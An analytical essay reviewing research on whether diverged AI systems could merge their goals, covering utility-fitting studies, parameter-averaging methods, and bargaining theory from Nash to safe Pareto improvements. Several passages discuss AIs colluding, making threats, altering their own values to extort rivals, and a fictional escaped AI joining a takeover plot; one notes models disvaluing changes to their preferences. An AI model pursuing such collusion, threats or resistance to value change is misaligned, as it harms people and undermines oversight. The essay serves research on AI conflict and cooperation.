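A reader of Dai's 2019 post on coordination objected that even an AI that behaved like a maximiser might have its utility function encoded in a neural network, in a form that is hard to write out. Jonathan Paulson argued in 2023 that if AIs have no explicit utility functions, saying they could merge them is not much better than saying humans could merge theirs.

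Dai had expected this, and replied that AIs would not have to write out their utility functions. They could isolate the parts of their networks that encode them, then optimise for a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. They would probably still have to look inside those parts to agree on the weights. If an AI's values were too entangled with the rest of its network for this, Dai saw no reason why there wouldn't be other AIs, nearly as intelligent, whose values could be separated cleanly. Those AIs could merge and would outcompete the entangled ones. In 2023 Dai added that self-improving AIs will probably end up with explicit values anyway, since these are harder to corrupt and make coordination easier.

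Dai's other reply does not require a utility function. Two AIs could negotiate a set of compromise values and give them to a successor they build together.

The argument from competition assumes that an AI with separable values can be nearly as capable as one whose values can't be separated. The most capable AIs so far are all trained networks, and nobody has found a clean boundary between their values and the rest of the network, which is some evidence against this assumption. Researchers can also partly test both replies on present models. Isolating a utility function only makes sense if a model's choices fit one, and building a compromise successor requires a way to combine two networks into one.

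### Whether a model's choices fit one utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models a long series of choices between two outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked each question several times and in both orders, which gave them the probability that the model would pick one outcome over the other. They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce these probabilities. They assumed that an outcome's utility wobbles from one asking to the next around an average μ, with variance σ², so that

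P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Φ is the cumulative standard normal curve, which turns a gap in utility into a probability. If x and y have the same average utility, the model picks x half the time. If x's average is higher by one combined standard deviation (the square root in the formula), the model picks x 84% of the time.

A model's preferences may not fit any utility function. For example, no utility function fits a model that prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of options formed a loop like this, and a utility function fitted the choices better as models got larger.

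Merging goals by a weighted sum requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. The standard way to measure this is with gambles. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models valued a lottery closer to the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

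The models also contained something a little like the component Dai had in mind. Linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, could predict the models' preferences. In larger models, they were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. This shows that the information is somewhere in the network, but not that the network uses it to decide, and a successor would need the part that decides.

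More capable models also had more similar utilities, even when they came from different developers. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. Two descendants of one model share even more training data.

### Later tests of the same claim

Mazeika and colleagues asked models what they preferred, but the answers had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out whichever task they picked. More capable models again had stronger preferences with fewer loops. The models tended to avoid tedious work, such as alphabetising, and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Several models also strongly favoured the option in a particular position, so Wang and colleagues had to correct for this.

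Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test, based on the idea that a model that prefers a fall in poverty to a kayak should still prefer it when the fall is larger. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika's list, wrote three better and three worse versions of each, and compared each series of seven with 30 other outcomes. A series passed if the model never became less likely to choose the outcome as it improved. On average, only 59.5% of series passed, with results ranging from 10.1% for a base model without fine-tuning to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. Larger models did not reliably do better. The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model did better than both the smaller and the larger one, although all three improved when they could reason before answering.

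This is weaker evidence against utility functions than it looks, because one dip anywhere in a series counts as a failure. If 8% of the steps between neighbouring versions went the wrong way at random, only about 60% of series would pass. The choices also followed the upward trend closely overall. However, the failures depended on the subject. Only about 40% of series passed on religion and personal freedom, compared with 68% on life and species (89% with reasoning). If two diverged AIs disagreed mainly about contested subjects, their utilities would be vaguest on the subjects they most needed to negotiate.

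Small changes in wording can also change the results a lot. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o gave utilitarian answers 99–100% of the time after the researcher reworded a well-known moral dilemma. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found that models' estimates of what a person would pay for various items did not fit any single utility function, though the models were judging someone else's preferences.

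A more serious problem for bargaining is that models may not act on the preferences they express. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that the choices of seven models were consistent. A fitted utility function correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if the entry won. Judges who did not know the outcome compared entries written for outcomes the model had ranked high with entries written for outcomes it had ranked low. The entries for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

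The models were capable of better work, since entries written after a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons with entries written without one. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but the offers had some effect, because entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no sponsor.

Hadfield and Koh (2025) discuss Mazeika's results in *An Economy of AI Agents* but remain cautious because, although AI agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Their caution seems right, since a fitted utility function summarises fairly well what a present model picks from a list but is a poor guide to what it will work towards. An AI that accepted a merger based on such a function could end up with a successor that answers questions as agreed but pursues something else.

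### Averaging the parameters of two networks

Engineers can already combine two neural networks into one without knowing either one's goals. If both networks have the same layout, each parameter in one has a counterpart in the other, and the simplest method is to average each pair. For example, if a parameter was 0.30 in the common ancestor and is now 0.38 in the drug-research AI and 0.32 in the data-centre AI, averaging gives 0.35. Another method, called task arithmetic, adds the two networks' changes together, multiplies the sum by a number that the engineer tunes, and adds the result to the ancestor's value. If that number is 0.7, the merged parameter is 0.30 + 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.37.

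It is surprising that either method works, because two networks can do the same job with their units arranged differently. If the first unit in one network detects cats and the second detects dogs, and the other network has them reversed, averaging produces two units that each half-detect both.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, showed that successfully merging two networks can depend on how much training they share. They made two copies of an image-recognition network at some point in its training, finished training them on the same images in different random orders, and mixed their parameters in various proportions. When they made the copies before any training, the mixtures did no better than random guessing, except with a very small network. When they made the copies after 3% of the training for one network, or 20%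 for a larger one, the mixtures were almost as accurate as the copies.

Early training apparently settles which parts of a network do what, and copies made afterwards keep that arrangement. Two separately trained superintelligences that met in space could not expect to get anything useful by averaging their parameters, even if their networks had the same architecture. Two AIs fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model might get a working network by averaging theirs.

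### Rewarded soups

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) applied averaging to models trained for different ends. A reward is a score that training pushes a model to raise. The usual way to serve two rewards is to train a model on their sum in fixed proportions, so anyone who wants different proportions has to train again. Rame and colleagues instead fine-tuned one copy of Meta's LLaMA-7b on each reward and averaged the copies' parameters in whatever proportion they liked.

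Rame and colleagues trained two copies of a pre-trained model to summarise news, rewarding one for completeness and the other for factual accuracy. They then averaged the copies' parameters in different proportions. This produced a range of compromises that did better on both rewards than a straight line between the two copies would predict. By a standard measure, the range was slightly worse than the one they got by training on combined rewards, but on summaries of Reddit posts it was slightly better. They credited the shared pre-trained start, which keeps the copies' parameters close together, and noted that attempts to line up the parts of unrelated networks had so far had only moderate success.

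A rewarded soup resembles a merger of goals, but the proportion in which someone mixes parameters is not the share each goal gets. Suppose the two AIs in the running example differ in only one parameter, which is 0 in the drug-research AI and 1 in the data-centre AI. Each AI's utility falls with the square of the parameter's distance from its own setting, but the data-centre AI loses four times as much for the same distance.

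| Successor's parameter | Drug-research AI's loss | Data-centre AI's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (drug-research AI's own) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 (average of the parameters) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 (best for equal shares) | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 1 (data-centre AI's own) | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

A successor that gave the two goals equal shares would set the parameter to 0.8. Averaging sets it to 0.5, which would be the best choice if the AIs had agreed on shares of 80–20 in favour of the drug-research AI. For equal shares, 0.5 is worse than keeping the data-centre AI's setting. In the theory behind rewarded soups, there is some suitable averaging proportion for any shares, but it need not equal them, although Rame and colleagues could sometimes use the same number for both. An engineer can try several proportions and keep the one that tests best. The mismatch is a bigger problem for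 two bargaining AIs, because one of them might agree to 50% and get 20%.

### Merging models trained for different values

More recent work has found further limits to mixing models. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) mixes models trained for neighbouring trade-offs between two objectives, but notes that the mixture is not guaranteed to behave like a model trained for the trade-off in between. According to *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025), mixing copies that differ a lot can produce a model that does poorly on every reward, which neither side would accept, whatever its share.

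Engineers can reduce the damage. *Bone Soups* (2025) covers more trade-offs between conflicting aims, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, partly by allowing negative proportions, which push the mixture away from one of the models in it. *VC-Soup* (2026) gets better mixtures by fine-tuning each model only on examples that are consistent across the different values. This filtering suits a developer who wants a well-behaved assistant, but it would be less useful to two AIs in a dispute because it leaves out the cases they disagree about.

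When two models are merged by averaging their parameters, how much training changed each model can matter more than the proportions in which they are mixed. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) combines a model trained to refuse requests with one trained to classify them. Every mixture kept the refusals and lost most of the ability to classify, because training for refusal had changed the parameters four to five times as much. If two AIs agreed to average their parameters equally, the one that had changed more since they separated could dominate the successor. Each would then have a reason to make its own changes larger before the merger.

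Averaging models can either repair or damage their safety training. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), describes methods that repair safety training after fine-tuning has damaged it, but warns that a merged model's safety may vary with its level of capability. Earlier work by Hammoud and colleagues, cited in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, found that including one misaligned model can compromise the safety of the whole mixture. A merger within a lineage could therefore correct one member's bad drift or spread it to the rest.

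### How compatibility fades

Descendants of one model start out compatible, but their parameters become harder to average as they train separately. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, measured this effect by fine-tuning eight copies of one image model, each on a different task, such as recognising car models, street numbers or textures. They merged all eight after varying amounts of training. They tested both full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter, and adapters, which train only a small set of added parameters.

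The table gives the merged model's average accuracy on the eight tasks and, in brackets, the number of training steps that gave the best result. The TIES method discards small changes and, where copies have moved a parameter in opposite directions, keeps only the changes in the majority direction.

| Merging method | Full fine-tuning, best | Full fine-tuning, 2,048 steps | Adapters, best | Adapters, 2,048 steps |
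|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 65.9% (2,048) | 65.9% | 65.4% (128) | 60.3% |
| Task arithmetic | 72.7% (256) | 69.8% | 67.0% (128) | 61.1% |
| TIES | 75.8% (256) | 73.8% | 66.9% (128) | 50.7% |

Between 256 and 2,048 steps of full fine-tuning, the separate copies' accuracy on their own tasks rose from 88.4% to about 90%, while most methods of merging them became less accurate. Plain averaging of these copies was an exception, but it was the least accurate of the three methods. The same pattern appeared in language models on seven tasks.

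Horoi and colleagues attribute this to memorisation late in training. Once a copy has learned the easy examples, most of its remaining training steps go towards memorising a few hard ones. The resulting parameter changes are specific to that copy's task and conflict with the changes in other copies. More than half of the examples that the copies got right and the merged model got wrong were among the hardest 30%.

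According to the mathematical analysis in *Model Merging* (2026), a copy's changes after one pass through its training examples still point in the direction that would most reduce its errors, starting from the ancestor's parameters. Adding several copies' changes together is therefore much like training the ancestor on all their tasks at once. With more passes, each copy's changes depend increasingly on how its parameters have already changed, and the sum approximates that joint training less accurately. In *CABS+* (2026), the parameters that different tasks changed overlapped most after three passes, and the overlap fell between the fifth and the tenth.

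How well a copy merges depends on what it learns as well as how long it trains. *Will it Merge?* (2026) found that copies merge best if the ancestor was already fairly good at the material used for fine-tuning, so a descendant that learned something its ancestor knew little about would probably be harder to merge. Developers can slow the loss of mergeability a little by keeping copies close to the ancestor. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) did this by penalising large training steps, which raised the merged model's accuracy by only 0.41 points.

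Most of these losses are small, but 2,048 steps is very little training compared with years of separate work. The experiments measured skills such as recognising images and answering questions, and goals might fade faster or more slowly than these skills. If goals fade in a similar way, a lineage that relied on averaging would have to recombine soon after splitting and often after that, while its members still had little to negotiate about.

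### Training a successor from several teachers

When models do not average well, developers can instead train a new model to imitate them. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a "see-saw effect" in ordinary merging, where improving the merged model in one field makes it worse in another. KAT-Coder's developers instead trained a new model, the student, using five specialist models as teachers. The student attempts a task, the specialist in that field gives its own probabilities for each successive piece of text, and training moves the student's probabilities closer to the specialist's. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using this method to combine an expert in reasoning and agentic work with an expert in helpfulness, safety and conversation.

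*Branch and Consolidate* (2026) applies the method to specialists that have diverged substantially, and averages their parameters only to give the student a good starting point. In *No Pain, More Gain*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) used teachers that came from the same model but had different further training, and found that the student could fail to recover some of their abilities.

This is the closest existing parallel to Dai's jointly built successor, and it requires no utility function. But the engineers send each kind of task to one teacher, so they never have to reconcile two teachers' answers to the same question. That is more like giving the members of Ngo's coalition separate areas of responsibility than maximising a weighted sum. The method would not settle how the successor should use a power station that both AIs wanted.

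One of Mazeika's experiments comes closer to combining goals. The researchers had language models play the members of a citizen assembly, using profiles from US census data, and recorded which outcomes the members preferred. They then fine-tuned a small Llama model to match the assembly's choices, which raised its agreement with the majority on test questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. Two AIs could do something similar by negotiating over a long list of choices and training a successor on the agreed answers. However, the fine-tuned model's answers to open questions matched its highest-utility option only 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6% before fine-tuning, so it acted on its new preferences no more reliably than on its old ones.

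In all these cases, people decided whether and how to merge the networks, which did not negotiate their shares and could not refuse. A developer can merge networks, test the result and discard it if it performs poorly. AIs handing over everything they owned would each need to predict the successor's behaviour well enough to prefer it to the disagreement point. They might also dislike the change itself. Larger models in Mazeika's study assigned lower utility to futures in which their own strongest preferences had reversed. This is not evidence that they would resist retraining, but an AI with such preferences would count a successor's different values against the deal.

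## How the shares would be set and why bargaining can fail

Even if two AIs could build a successor with any goal, they would still have to agree on one, and each would want its own goal to count for more. Economists usually analyse such disputes with a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950.

### Nash's bargaining solution

A party's gain from a deal is whatever it gets beyond its disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome with the highest product of the two gains,

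(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities from the deal and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point.

Suppose AIs A and B both want a stock of chips worth 100, and each values every chip equally. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, in which each side would lose 10. A therefore expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Peace leaves 20 more to share, and Nash's rule divides this surplus equally, so A gets 60 and B gets 40. The product of their gains is 10 × 10 = 100. If A got 62 and B got 38, the product would be 12 × 8 = 96.

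This matches the 60–40 split in Alexander's essay, but only because war reduces both sides' expected payoffs by the same amount. If it reduced only B's payoff, by 20, A would expect 60 from fighting and B would expect 20, and the rule would give A 70.

Nash derived the rule from four conditions. The deal must be Pareto-optimal, and parties in identical positions must get the same payoff. Rescaling either party's utilities must not change the deal, nor must removing options the parties would have rejected anyway. The rescaling condition is useful for a merger because the AIs don't have to agree on a common scale first. Doubling all of B's utilities doubles every product, so the same deal still has the highest one.

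The rule also yields weights for a merged goal. In the running example, the drug-research AI expects 56 from a war and the data-centre AI expects 44. The joint plan gives each of them 82, so they gain 26 and 38, and no other outcome or lottery gives a higher product of gains. A weighted sum of their scores is also highest under this plan if each AI's weight is proportional to the other's gain. The weights are therefore 38 to 26, or about 59 to 41 in favour of the drug-research AI, which gains less from the deal.

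In the chips example, both sides gain 10, so the weights are 50–50 even though the split is 60–40. As in Ngo's cake example, a successor with equal weights would not care who got the chips, so the AIs would have to write the split itself into the deal.

Nothing obliges two AIs to use Nash's rule. The table applies two well-known alternatives to the running example.

| Rule | Principle | Drug-research AI | Data-centre AI |
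|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Highest product of gains | 82 | 82 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Each side gets the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain | 84.2 | 76.8 |
| Egalitarian | Both sides gain the same amount | 85.6 | 73.6 |

The last two rules use a lottery that gives the drug-research AI everything 12% or 20% of the time, depending on the rule, and otherwise selects the joint plan. The egalitarian rule also requires a common scale. Each AI could defend the rule that favours it as the fair one, so they might have to bargain over which rule to use.

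### Why rational parties fight

Now suppose B privately believes it has a 65% chance of winning, perhaps because it has a weapon A doesn't know about. B expects 0.65 × 100 − 10 = 55 from a war, so it demands at least 55. A still thinks its own chance is 60% and demands at least 50. Together they demand at least 105 out of 100, so no deal can satisfy both.

In general, a deal exists only if the parties' combined overconfidence is worth no more than what they would together lose by fighting. Their estimates of their own chances of winning should add up to 100%, but here they add up to 125%. The excess is worth 25, and they would lose only 20 by fighting. A more destructive war can make peace easier to reach. If each side stood to lose 15, A would settle for 45 and B for 50, leaving 5 to share.

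In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) argued that under very broad conditions, rational states would all prefer some settlement to a risky and costly fight. Fearon found two reasons convincing for why such states might still fight. One is that they have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. The other is that they may be unable to commit to a deal. Fearon gave less weight to a third possible reason, that they cannot divide what they are fighting over.

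B cannot simply tell A its chances, because it has an incentive to misrepresent them. If B had a 40% chance but persuaded A that the odds were even, Nash's rule would give B 50 instead of 40. A knows this, so it discounts what B says even when B is telling the truth. B could show A the weapon, but A might then find a defence against it. AIs may have better ways to reveal such facts than states do.

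Commitment problems are most dangerous when power is shifting. Suppose B's chance of winning will rise from 40% to 70% by next year. A can get 50 by fighting now, but if it waits, B can reopen the terms and Nash's rule will leave A with 30. A will attack unless B can bind itself not to use its new strength. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence and describes commitment as the larger of the two problems. A completed merger would solve this problem for AIs, since no separate B would remain.

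The third reason is also largely a commitment problem. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) gives the example of two countries that want the same indivisible holy site. They could draw lots for it, but the loser might attack anyway, as in the earlier example of the ten-sided die.

### When neither side knows what the other would accept

Private information can prevent good deals even when nobody is threatening war. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a theorem about a seller and a buyer of a single item. Each privately knows what the item is worth to it, and knows only how likely the other's possible values are. The two values are independent, and their ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure beforehand that a trade would be worthwhile. Both sides care only about their average gain. Under these conditions, no procedure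 can have all of the following properties:

- The two trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.
- Each does best by reporting its value honestly, if the other does too.
- Each expects to do at least as well as it would by staying out.
- No outsider has to subsidise the trade.

Suppose the data-centre AI owns a laboratory that the drug-research AI might buy, and each AI's value for it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Each writes down a price, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. The buyer writes less than its true value and the seller writes more. In the standard solution, they trade only if the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's, and they lose about 16% of the possible gains from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better in this case.

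This problem affects trade as well as merging. A merger is a little like a sale, in that each AI gives up resources in return for influence over the successor, so the AIs may hold out for better terms in the same way. But descendants of one model may know roughly what each other's values are. If both AIs valued the laboratory at between 45 and 55, they would miss only trades worth less than 2.5.

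The theorem also does not cover every kind of ownership. The economists Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer later showed that partners who own equal shares of an asset can give it to whichever of them values it most. The theorem would not apply either if each AI could verify the other's values, because that information would no longer be private.

### Preparing for the negotiation

If the terms of a merger depend on who would probably win a war, each AI has a reason to raise its chance of winning before it bargains. Suppose A and B can each spend 5 on weapons, which raises the buyer's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. They then divide the chips by Nash's rule. The table shows what each has left after paying for its weapons.

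| Who builds weapons | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 40 |
| Only A | 65 | 30 |
| Only B | 50 | 45 |
| Both | 55 | 35 |

Each AI does better by building weapons, whatever the other does, so both build them. This leaves the odds unchanged, and each has wasted 5.

Defenders of merging reply that the AIs can predict the outcome of an arms race without having one. The race would leave A with 55 and B with 35, and they can use that outcome as the disagreement point, which gives each AI credit for the weapons it could have built. A deal signed now saves the 10 that the race would use up. They split it equally, so A gets 60 and B gets 40, and neither builds anything.

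This reply works in the example, but it assumes that the AIs start talking before they start building and can tell that neither is building in secret. Two AIs that meet for the first time might manage that, but a lineage diverges gradually, and its members may have no obvious moment to begin negotiating as rivals. The AIs would also need to make the same prediction about the arms race. If each expected to win it, their demands would again add up to more than 100.

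If the shares reflect the damage a conflict would do, they also reward the ability to do harm. Suppose A could build a device that raised B's losses in a war from 10 to 30 without improving A's own chance of winning. B would then expect only 10 from a war, and Nash's rule would give A 70 of the chips instead of 60. If the AIs set the shares as though A had built the device, they would avoid the waste of building it, but A would still extort 10 more chips from B by being able to build it.

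An AI could also change what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an advanced AI might alter its utility function to bargain better, make threats or resist blackmail. This would work only if other agents could partly observe the change. (The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of any intelligence can have almost any goal. Miller and colleagues see a conflict with it because the AI's intelligence would affect which goal it ended up with.)

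If A stopped caring about its own losses in a war, it would expect 60 from fighting, and its share of the chips would rise to 65. But in a merger, the successor would pursue the altered goal, so an AI would do best to change only how it feels about conflict.

Goal drift could have the same effect without anyone intending it. Suppose the data-centre AI gradually stopped caring about the destruction a war would cause. In the running example, its expected utility from fighting would rise from 44 to 64. Its Nash weight would rise from 41 to 59, while the drug-research AI's would fall from 59 to 41. The joint plan would still win, but in later, closer decisions the successor would lean towards the data-centre AI because that AI had lost more of their common ancestor's concern for people.

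### A fictional settlement

In AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), one side loses most of the universe because it cares about harm. Elara-3, an American AI, shares the goals of the people it works for. Its rivals are Deep-2, the leading Chinese AI, and Agent-4, an American model that has escaped from its developer. The rivals secretly work together, gain control of weapons in many countries and start producing biological weapons with terrorist groups. Even so, they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%.

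They then offer Elara-3 a deal in which it can do as it likes with Earth and the three AIs divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government. The AIs build a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the agreement.

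In the scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose an all-out war, yet they get 75% of space between them. Elara-3 accepts this because it hates the death and destruction a war would bring, and because it would rather have a small share for certain than risk losing everything. Its two rivals are much more willing to gamble.

Both reasons are consistent with Nash's rule, which gives less to a party that dislikes risk. Suppose two equally powerful AIs divide 100 units and get nothing if they fail to agree. If one values every unit equally and the other's utility is the square root of its share, the rule gives the first about 67 units and the second about 33.

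But that much risk aversion would not explain the deal in the story. If Elara-3's utility were the square root of its percentage of space, and its chance of winning were 90%, a war would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, the same as 81% of space for certain. A 25% share is worth only 5. Elara-3 would accept that share only if the destruction lowered the value of a war by at least 4, or if it cared far less about distant space than a square root implies. The second is plausible for an AI with human values, since Elara-3 keeps Earth whatever happens to the rest.

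The scenario's writers also found it plausible that the deal would collapse and a world war would follow. They chose the ending where the deal holds largely because it was easier to work out. The story is therefore not evidence of how AIs would bargain, but it illustrates how making a threat can benefit even a side that expects to lose.

### Races to commit

A party can also increase its share by making a demand that it cannot withdraw. Once the other side sees that the demand is fixed, it must either accept or fight. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs that can each build a successor bound to demand 60% of a disputed resource. If each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either sees its rival's.

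In the example with the chips, A will accept anything above 50 and B anything above 30. If only A commits itself, it can demand 68 and leave B with 32. If only B commits itself, it can demand 48 and leave A with 52. If both commit themselves, the demands add up to 116 and they go to war, which is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. If neither does, they settle at 60 for A and 40 for B.

Suppose A thinks there is a probability q that B has already committed. By committing too, A gains 8 if B has not (68 instead of 60) and loses 2 if B has (50 instead of 52). Committing is therefore worthwhile when 8 × (1 − q) is more than 2 × q, or when q is below 80%. The same calculation applies to B, so each AI may rationally make its demand while thinking it quite likely that the other has done the same. If each commits with a probability of exactly 80%, neither has a reason to change, and they end up at war 64%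 of the time.

An AI could make a demand that lapses if it turns out to be incompatible with the other side's. DiGiovanni points out that this may not help, because a rival that knew about this clause could exploit it by demanding a lot. Each AI might then leave the clause out.

Coming from the same lineage could make such a race better or worse. Two AIs that reason alike may realise that each will demand whatever the other does, and settle for equal shares. But they may also reach the same aggressive conclusion at the same time, much as AI agents that had received the same warning all avoided the same road.

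### Why capable AIs might still fight

DiGiovanni and Clifton, who were co-authors in 2022, work on these problems at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs. Clifton and colleagues accept that AIs may be much better than people at proving what they know and keeping their promises. One possible tool they list is the value handshake, which they describe as building a successor whose goal is to act according to a treaty. They ask why AIs with such tools might still fight.

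Bargaining could fail if AIs become able to start a devastating war well before they can design a trustworthy successor or understand a rival's inner workings. An AI that could design such a successor might still put it off, because the work takes time and a competitor could use that time to get ahead. Both problems seem most likely while AIs are still developing quickly.

Other problems could persist even among very advanced AIs. A large civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many details that nobody could establish it without running computationally intensive simulations. Two perfectly honest and reliable AIs could also commit themselves to incompatible demands, because each would have to choose its demand before knowing the other's.

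Some AIs might not regard war as much of a loss. A spiteful AI would value the harm to its opponent, and an unforgiving one might prefer endless punishment to any settlement but the one it wants. Clifton and colleagues consider the extreme forms unlikely, but even mild spite reduces the range of deals both sides would accept. Training could encourage spite by rewarding agents for beating each other instead of for doing well, since an agent can improve its relative score by hurting its rivals.

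If AIs became somewhat better at binding themselves, they might for a time carry out more threats, because a threat is more useful when the other side believes it. Clifton and colleagues are therefore unsure whether giving AIs a greater ability to commit would help. This is a problem for Dai's argument, in which AIs use their ability to make binding deals to cooperate.

### Safe Pareto improvements

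Researchers at the Center and elsewhere have looked for agreements that AIs could accept without first settling who deserves what. One example is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they were going to use.

DiGiovanni gives an example in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. A plans to demand a 50% share. B plans to demand 80% and set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Their demands are incompatible, so the device goes off. Now suppose both add a clause to their plans saying that if the talks fail and both sides have the clause, each will try to take over without using any doomsday device. Neither has to change its demand or admit that the other's is fair. They may still fight, but both prefer this to a conflict in which the device goes off.

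They could go further and agree to accept the result of a simulated war. This would help even in the case where A and B together want 105 chips and there are only 100. A expects 50 chips from a real war and B expects 55, but they expect 60 and 65 from a simulated one because it destroys nothing. As with Critch and Russell's cake, both can welcome the bet because they disagree about the odds. However, the simulation would have to account for B's secret weapon, and the loser would have to honour the result.

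Making conflict less harmful may also tempt both sides to demand more, as insured people sometimes take greater risks. DiGiovanni suggests that an AI should join only if its counterpart will make the same demands it would have made otherwise. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) gives conditions under which each side would choose to take part. The results rest on assumptions that are strong for trained neural networks. According to DiGiovanni, the AIs must commit themselves independently and be able to verify how each other's strategies would have responded to different offers.

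Another kind of safe improvement uses a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what someone really cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob could make his AI agent care about stopping Alice from burning $100 exactly as much as it cares about stopping the advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refused and she carried out the threat, Bob would lose nothing.

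Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could behave like this in 101 invented scenarios. They tried simple instructions, fine-tuning, and a three-step procedure in which the model detected the substitute threat, translated it into an ordinary one, and answered the ordinary threat in a separate conversation. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure worked about equally well, and both worked much better than instructions alone. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects.

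In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats (such as one to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas) as much as to real ones, until the researchers told them not to. The fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so the results probably understate what current models could do. The results also cover only the target's behaviour, and surrogate goals protect the target only if the threatener believes in them and changes its threat.

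### How often a safe improvement exists

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) includes an example based on the game of Chicken. Two players each choose to dare or swerve, and if both dare, they crash. The second player can also concede, but never would, because swerving always gives that player more. If the second player conceded while the first dared, the first would get 8 and the second 0. This total is higher than in any outcome of ordinary Chicken, so the players could share the extra if they agreed on terms.

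They do this by playing a substitute game first. Each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and then they use a rule they agreed on beforehand to decide what to do in the real game and who pays whom. For instance, if the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and receives a payment of 3.

| Choices (first player, second player) | Original result | Result of the substitute game |
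|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new figure is half the old one plus 2.5. Rescaling utilities like this doesn't affect an agent's choices, so the players should write down whatever they would have done in the original game. Neither has to predict what that is, since every result is better than before for at least one player and worse for neither. They can still crash, but the crash would harm them much less.

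Sauerberg and Oesterheld then generated 350,000 random two-player games to see how often such improvements exist. Without payments, this method found one in about 9% of the games, compared with 46% with payments. But 71% of the improvements with payments could help only one of the players. A player who gains nothing has little reason to agree, and might hold out for a share that the method cannot give without changing how the game is played.

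They also describe a method that uses an outsider, who pays in advance for any money left over. The players always choose the outcome with the highest total payoff, but pay each other as though the substitute game had decided the result. This works in nearly every game whose total payoff is not fixed, but two AIs dividing up the universe might have trouble finding an outsider.

If several safe improvements exist, the players have to choose one, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made this choice more contentious. The dispute over shares can therefore return in a milder form, in which the players play the original game if they fail to agree.

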